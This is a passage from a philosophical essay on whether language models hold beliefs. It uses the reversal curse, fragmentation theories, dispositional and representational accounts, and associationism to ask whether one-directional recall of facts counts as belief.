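People are also better at retrieving some things in one direction. Asked which letter comes before Q, many people silently recite part of the alphabet until they reach Q. In *Structure and Process in Alphabetic Retrieval* (1983), David Klahr, William Chase and Eugene Lovelace timed people on questions like this and found that they took longer to name the letter before a given letter than the letter after it. The times suggested that people enter the alphabet at certain points and search forwards. This search is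 much like a model's guessing and checking, but nobody would deny that these people believe that P comes before Q.

However, the alphabet is a sequence that people learn by rote, while a name with a description is more like a pair of items. Research on memory for pairs makes people look less like language models. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in *The Principle of Associative Symmetry* (1962) that a link between two items is equally strong in both directions. They attributed the usual advantage of forward recall to practice. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly produce the second item of each pair but only read the first, so the first is harder to produce in any situation. The difference should largely disappear when both items are equally easy to produce.

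This closely resembles the output bias that Lampinen and colleagues found in their fine-tuned model, which tended to output names it had been trained to produce. Chaudhry and colleagues equalised practice, roughly as Asch and Ebenholtz would have recommended, by training the model to produce every name in the dataset. The model still failed on reverse queries.

In *Associative Symmetry and Memory Theory* (2002), Michael Kahana tested people on the same word pairs in both directions. Success on a pair in one direction strongly predicted success on it in the other, as one would expect if a person forms a single record of the pair. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a record in models and found what appeared to be two separate entries.

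The human evidence is enough to reject the premise that a belief must be equally easy to retrieve from either end. People and models still differ, because people show a moderate and variable asymmetry, while the fine-tuned models scored close to zero in the reverse direction. One possible reason is that a person who reads a sentence holds it in mind for a few seconds and can think about it from either side before it becomes a lasting memory, whereas ordinary training has no such stage. If this speculative explanation is correct, the right human comparison would be someone who could store a sentence without ever thinking about it.

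### Belief in fragments

Some philosophers hold a view called fragmentation, on which a person has several bodies of belief that guide different parts of their behavior and aren't all available at once. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. If Lucille had a single set of beliefs, it would either include the name, which makes her failure to answer the first question puzzling, or omit it, which makes her answer to the second puzzling.

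Egan takes other cases from the philosophers who developed the view. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used one consistent map in some situations and another in others, rather than a single inconsistent map in all of them. Robert Stalnaker's example is a shrewd chess player who can't put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player gives his friends sincere but terrible advice, yet plays expertly himself.

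Models provide close parallels to all three. The models that learned Daphne Barrington's name first are like Lucille, since they couldn't produce the name from her description but often picked it from a list. An edited model that names England when asked which country's capital is Paris, but almost never names Paris when asked for England's capital, is like Lewis in Princeton. The model that solved physics problems with an inverse cube law of gravity but rejected a statement of that law is like the chess player.

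Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, whose work Egan draws on, represent a fragmented believer with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. For name-first facts, a rough table for language models (the rows come from different models) would look like this:

| What the prompt contains | What the model can usually give |
|---|---|
| The name | The description |
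| The description | Nothing better than an unrelated name |
| The description and four names, including the right one | The right name, well above chance |
| The description, with room to reason in writing | The right name occasionally, after a search |

Fragmentation theorists can therefore answer the argument from isolation by saying that information can be a belief even if it guides only some behavior. A person who forgets during a power cut that the computer also needs electricity (another of Egan's examples) still believes it.

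One answer is that the reversal curse is a failure to access a belief, not a missing inference. This fits especially well with how Lewis and Stalnaker represent belief. They treat a belief state as a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be that the believer hasn't ruled out. Every world in which Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" is also a world in which the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. The two sentences therefore have the same content, so a model that believes one believes the other. Someone who thinks beliefs are more like sentences in the head will object that turning one sentence into the other is an inference, and that the model fails to make it.

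Egan worries that if a theorist can assign a different fragment to every situation, any pattern of behavior will fit the theory, and an access table becomes a list of what the subject does. He asks for limits on how finely a theorist may divide situations. Using fragments to explain sensitivity to wording comes close to violating any such limit. One of Jang and colleagues' models gave the correct capital when the prompt ended in "is" but usually failed when the list form ended in a colon, and a fragment of belief for each punctuation mark would explain nothing. The reversal curse is a better candidate for fragmentation because a single condition, whether the question starts where the training sentence started, covers thousands of facts, and a researcher can predict the result from the training text before testing the model.

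The fine-tuned models still differ from Lucille, who presumably learned the name as an answer at some point and has lost easy access to it. The log-probability tests gave no sign that the models ever had a path from the description to the name. Egan's theory allows for a belief that surfaces only when someone supplies the answer, but the closer a case comes to that, the less we explain by calling it a belief.

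### Three kinds of theory

Theories of belief differ over what would count as a belief in a model. Dispositional theories identify a belief with a readiness to behave in certain ways. Representational theories require an internal state that represents the fact and plays the right part in producing behavior. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain what it does.

Beckmann suggests a way to apply the dispositional idea to language models. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in someone's current thinking and dispositional when the person holds it without currently thinking about it, as most people believe that Paris is in France while they are cooking. Beckmann proposes that occurrent beliefs correspond to features in a model's activations during a particular computation, and dispositional beliefs to associations in its weights, which the right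 trigger retrieves. He leaves the details to future work.

The reversal curse raises the question of whether a disposition with one trigger is enough for belief. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the classic dispositional account, describes the belief that the ice is thin as a bundle of tendencies to tell others so, object when they deny it, draw conclusions from it, skate carefully and imagine accidents. On Ryle's account, a single tendency to say "thin" after hearing "the ice is" would be only a verbal habit. Shanahan (2022) illustrates the difference in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model that gives "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" has learned something about word sequences, but there is no proposition here for it to believe.

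Beckmann's mapping needs some way to separate facts from nursery rhymes, since both are associations in the weights. One candidate is how widely the model can use what it recalls. A fine-tuned model can recall Daphne Barrington's film only when given her name, but it can then use the film in an answer, a story or a written argument, whereas nothing follows from recalling the word "little" in a nursery rhyme. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that the model partly believes the fact. Egan mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's work on "in-between" belief, which deals with people who have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, and the fine-tuned models seem to fit that description.

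Representational theories of belief focus on the form of the stored state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a model can grasp a contingent fact by linking an internal feature for Michael Jordan to one for basketball player, so that its answer reflects more than the probability of a string of words. The paper describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the bridge's name, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to several languages and to images. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

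A feature like this matters for reversal because both the name and descriptions activate it, so a model can get from a description to a landmark that appears in thousands of texts. A model that has read thirty paraphrases about Daphne Barrington, all beginning with her name, probably has no comparable feature for her. That is an inference, since nobody seems to have looked for one. If it is right, a representational theorist could accept that models have beliefs about the Golden Gate Bridge and deny that they have any about her.

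Such a theorist also has to decide what the representation is. The weights might be better described as a capacity to form a representation, which exists only when the model computes it. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and it doesn't contain the fact as parts that the model could rearrange, the way a sentence contains its words. On this view, the stored fact would produce beliefs but would not itself be a belief.

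Interpretationists care about behavior, not how the weights encode it, so a gap in behavior is more serious for them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability as possibly the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, because small changes of wording can greatly change behavior. They consider two replies, that each conversation contains a separate agent with its own beliefs, and that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind outputs that only look inconsistent.

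Neither reply deals well with reversal. A model that wanted to please its user would have no reason to withhold Daphne Barrington's name. If each conversation is treated as a new agent, what the agent believes would, oddly, depend on the order of the questions. If the user first asks who Daphne Barrington is, the model writes that she directed "A Journey Through Time" and can then use that text to name the director. If the user asks about the director first, it fails. An interpreter would have to say that the first agent believes the fact in both forms and the second doesn't.

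### Four criteria, and which of them reversal threatens

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose criteria for belief that suit the study of models. Researchers can't pay a model to state its real opinions, as economists pay people, but they can inspect every number inside it. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing text. They list four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

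- Accuracy: the representation should usually be right about matters on which one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and treat sentences with the same meaning alike.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing text.

Reversal failures threaten coherence most directly. Herrmann and Levinstein say, for example, that a model should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since both describe the same arrangement. They connect this requirement to Donald Davidson's argument that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit with others wouldn't be beliefs at all. Their reasons for requiring coherence are partly practical. In earlier work, they found that a published method for identifying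 a model's beliefs classified over 80% of common facts correctly, but only 40–60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A method whose results depend on how the same meaning is worded is probably measuring something other than belief.

The model may also fail the criterion of use. Even if it represents the fact about Daphne Barrington as true, it doesn't draw on that representation when asked who directed her work. Accuracy is less of a problem, because what the model has stored is correct, though incomplete. Uniformity is also less of a problem, because it concerns subject matter, and the reversal curse affects facts about invented celebrities and real parents alike.

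But a test of these criteria might not detect the reversal curse. To check coherence, a researcher gives the model a complete sentence and reads its internal vectors, typically with a probe like those in the belief-depth experiments. The sentence "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" contains the name, so a model that had learned only the link from her name to her description could look up the description, match it to the sentence and mark the sentence as true. It would pass for the same reason that Lucille recognises "Gretl". A model could therefore score perfectly on coherence and still never be able to produce the name from the description. No study described here has run this test on facts that a model learned in one direction, though it would be easy to do.

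The same problem affects a proposal for measuring how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a statement *p* by asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and comparing the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

credence in *p* = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

Dividing by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities removes the probability of evasive answers. The question again includes every name in the statement. In Xu and colleagues' editing experiments, edited models did far better on yes/no questions about a reversed fact than on open-ended ones, so a measure based on yes/no answers would greatly overstate what a model can recall.

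Hofweber and colleagues also raise the prior question of whether a model's internal states can be beliefs at all. In their view, a false belief is defective, but a false daydream isn't. If a model has only learned to continue text, its states serve to predict text well, and a false representation that does so isn't defective. Those states therefore aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change what the states are for, and so can training on text that developers selected because it was true.

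On this view, fine-tuning on sentences about Daphne Barrington doesn't by itself create beliefs, because it rewards the prediction of words. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers even choose the documents for being false. Yet the implanted facts end up in an assistant that earlier training had rewarded for truthful answers, and the model defends them as true. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss such a case, and their theory could count the implanted facts as beliefs or not. They also deny that a purely pretrained model ought to be coherent, since it learns from text that contradicts itself. If they are right, the reversal curse in such a model isn't a failure of rationality.

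Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can settle whether a model has beliefs. They worry mainly about a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent and argue accordingly, whatever she privately thinks. Accepted claims guide behavior and have to fit together to some extent, so a representation of one could meet much the same criteria as a representation of a belief. But belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake, so telling which one a model has requires observing its behavior in many contexts.

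Under the distinction between belief and acceptance, a model's use of a false fact from its system prompt often resembles acceptance, since models used such facts consistently and then gave them up when challenged. A fact implanted in the weights is steadier across contexts, as a belief should be, but a model that keeps it after being told that the false fact was implanted isn't responding well to evidence. The distinction fits people better than it fits either of these cases.

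### Do models only associate?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, offer a different way to understand a fact that a model can use in only one direction. They argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, the way the smell of a food can bring back nausea. In an associative transition, one mental state leads directly to another, without following a rule and without the first being a reason for the second.

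We can judge whether a link is associative by what changes it. Suppose someone gets sick from eating poisoned lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. Knowing that the poison was to blame won't remove their disgust at the smell. Extinction (smelling the dish many times without getting sick) can, and so can counterconditioning (pairing the smell with something pleasant). If only these methods can change a link, and reasons can't, then it is probably associative.

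Gottlieb and colleagues then compare ways of changing a model. They classify further training on text as extinction, since a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit after reading enough text in which the words don't occur together. Reinforcement learning from human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a bad score discourages an answer such as "that's a stupid question". Adjusting the randomness of a model's output resembles attaching electrodes to a brain, and it reveals nothing about the links between words. They argue that conversation doesn't give a model reasons either, though it appears to, because it doesn't alter the weights. In their view, a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.

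This description fits stored facts well. Associations can be stronger in one direction (their example is that "mango" brings "fruit" to mind more often than the reverse), so the reversal curse is unsurprising. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on their training documents had little effect on most of the implanted facts, just as knowing about the poison has little effect on the nausea. Trained models also often kept a false fact after researchers had told them where it came from. Gottlieb and colleagues would predict this pattern, but it isn't conclusive because, as Egan notes, people also keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was bad.

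Inference from the prompt is much harder to fit into their account. After reading a sentence about two invented people once, a model can answer questions that start from either person. If the sentence changes, the answers change immediately, with no repeated pairing or reward. The mechanism also seems general, since Feng and Steinhardt's order labels worked for any name and carried over between tasks. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, whose theory Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, set a similar requirement for simple inference, which is that the transition must depend on the structure of the thoughts, not on what they are about. The fit isn't perfect, since Lampinen and colleagues' model reversed facts in its prompt much less well when the names were nonsense words. However, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind can have a rule built in and still often fail to follow it.

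Gottlieb and colleagues concede that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association. Their reply depends on the claim that only weights can hold beliefs, which there is good reason to doubt. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, can still hear that a bridge is closed and take another road. We would say the closure was their reason, even though they will forget it in ten minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements, along with standing beliefs, as thoughts. A model's activations are a natural place to look for such judgements, and Beckmann's mapping puts occurrent beliefs there.

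Some philosophers argue that facts in context can't be beliefs because a deployed model's weights are frozen, but Goldstein and Levinstein come close to the opposite view. They discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if its owner could revise it in response to strong evidence. A deployed model can't revise its weights, but what it represents in its activations changes as it reads. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument could therefore allow models occurrent beliefs, represented in activations, while denying them dispositional beliefs, stored in weights.

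Both sides may have divided the system in the wrong place. A more modest claim than Gottlieb and colleagues' is that a model retrieves facts from its weights by association, and sometimes draws inferences from those facts once they are in its context. Even the claim about retrieval needs qualifying, because Wang and Sun's single-embedding models applied what they had learned about opposite relations to facts they had seen in only one direction. Training those models doesn't seem to have been a matter of weakening or rewarding particular pairings.

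### The word "belief" and the question of who believes

Much of this disagreement comes from applying the word "belief" to different things. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, warned about this in 2022. He distinguished the bare model, a function from text to probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot. He argued that the bare model can be said to store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but that nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it. On his account, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world.

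In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denied having meant that a system which predicts text could never have beliefs, as some readers had thought. He said his concern was with how people should use words. The word "belief" normally applies to people and animals that find things out and change what they do. A simple chatbot asked whether a particular pot is full of water can't walk over and look. The word needs fewer caveats as a system gains the ability to see images, look things up, run programs or control a body. By that standard, Shanahan should find the word less misleading for the agents of 2026 that search the web and test their own code than for the chatbots of 2022, though he didn't say when it would need no caveats.

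His caution applies to much of what researchers say about the reversal curse. "The model knows who Daphne Barrington is but doesn't know who directed her film" is convenient but misleads a listener who imagines a person with a strange gap in their memory. "The weights support retrieval from the name but not from the title" avoids this. But someone who wants to predict whether a model will defend an implanted falsehood against an argument will probably do better by treating the falsehood as a belief than by thinking about the weights.

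Shanahan's distinction also affects the argument from isolation. If the believer is the bare model, a stored fact must qualify as a belief without help from the context, and the model's failure to produce the fact's reverse in a single pass is strong evidence against it. If the believer is the model together with its context, the reasoning it writes is part of its thinking. Stored facts can combine through that text, so far fewer of them are isolated. The drawback is that the believer changes with every conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that a model's beliefs might change as training alters its weights or as it reads a prompt, and they think it more reasonable to expect consistency within a conversation than across rounds of training.

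Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind* (1998) suggests drawing the boundary even wider. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. They argue that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks up the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. A language model with a searchable store of documents is in a similar position. It could find a sentence about Daphne Barrington from either her name or the title of her work, so on Clark and Chalmers's view the whole system might believe the fact in a form it can use in both directions, although the weights alone do not. They also required that Otto trust his notebook automatically, and the unmodified Qwen3-8B did not treat its prompt that way.
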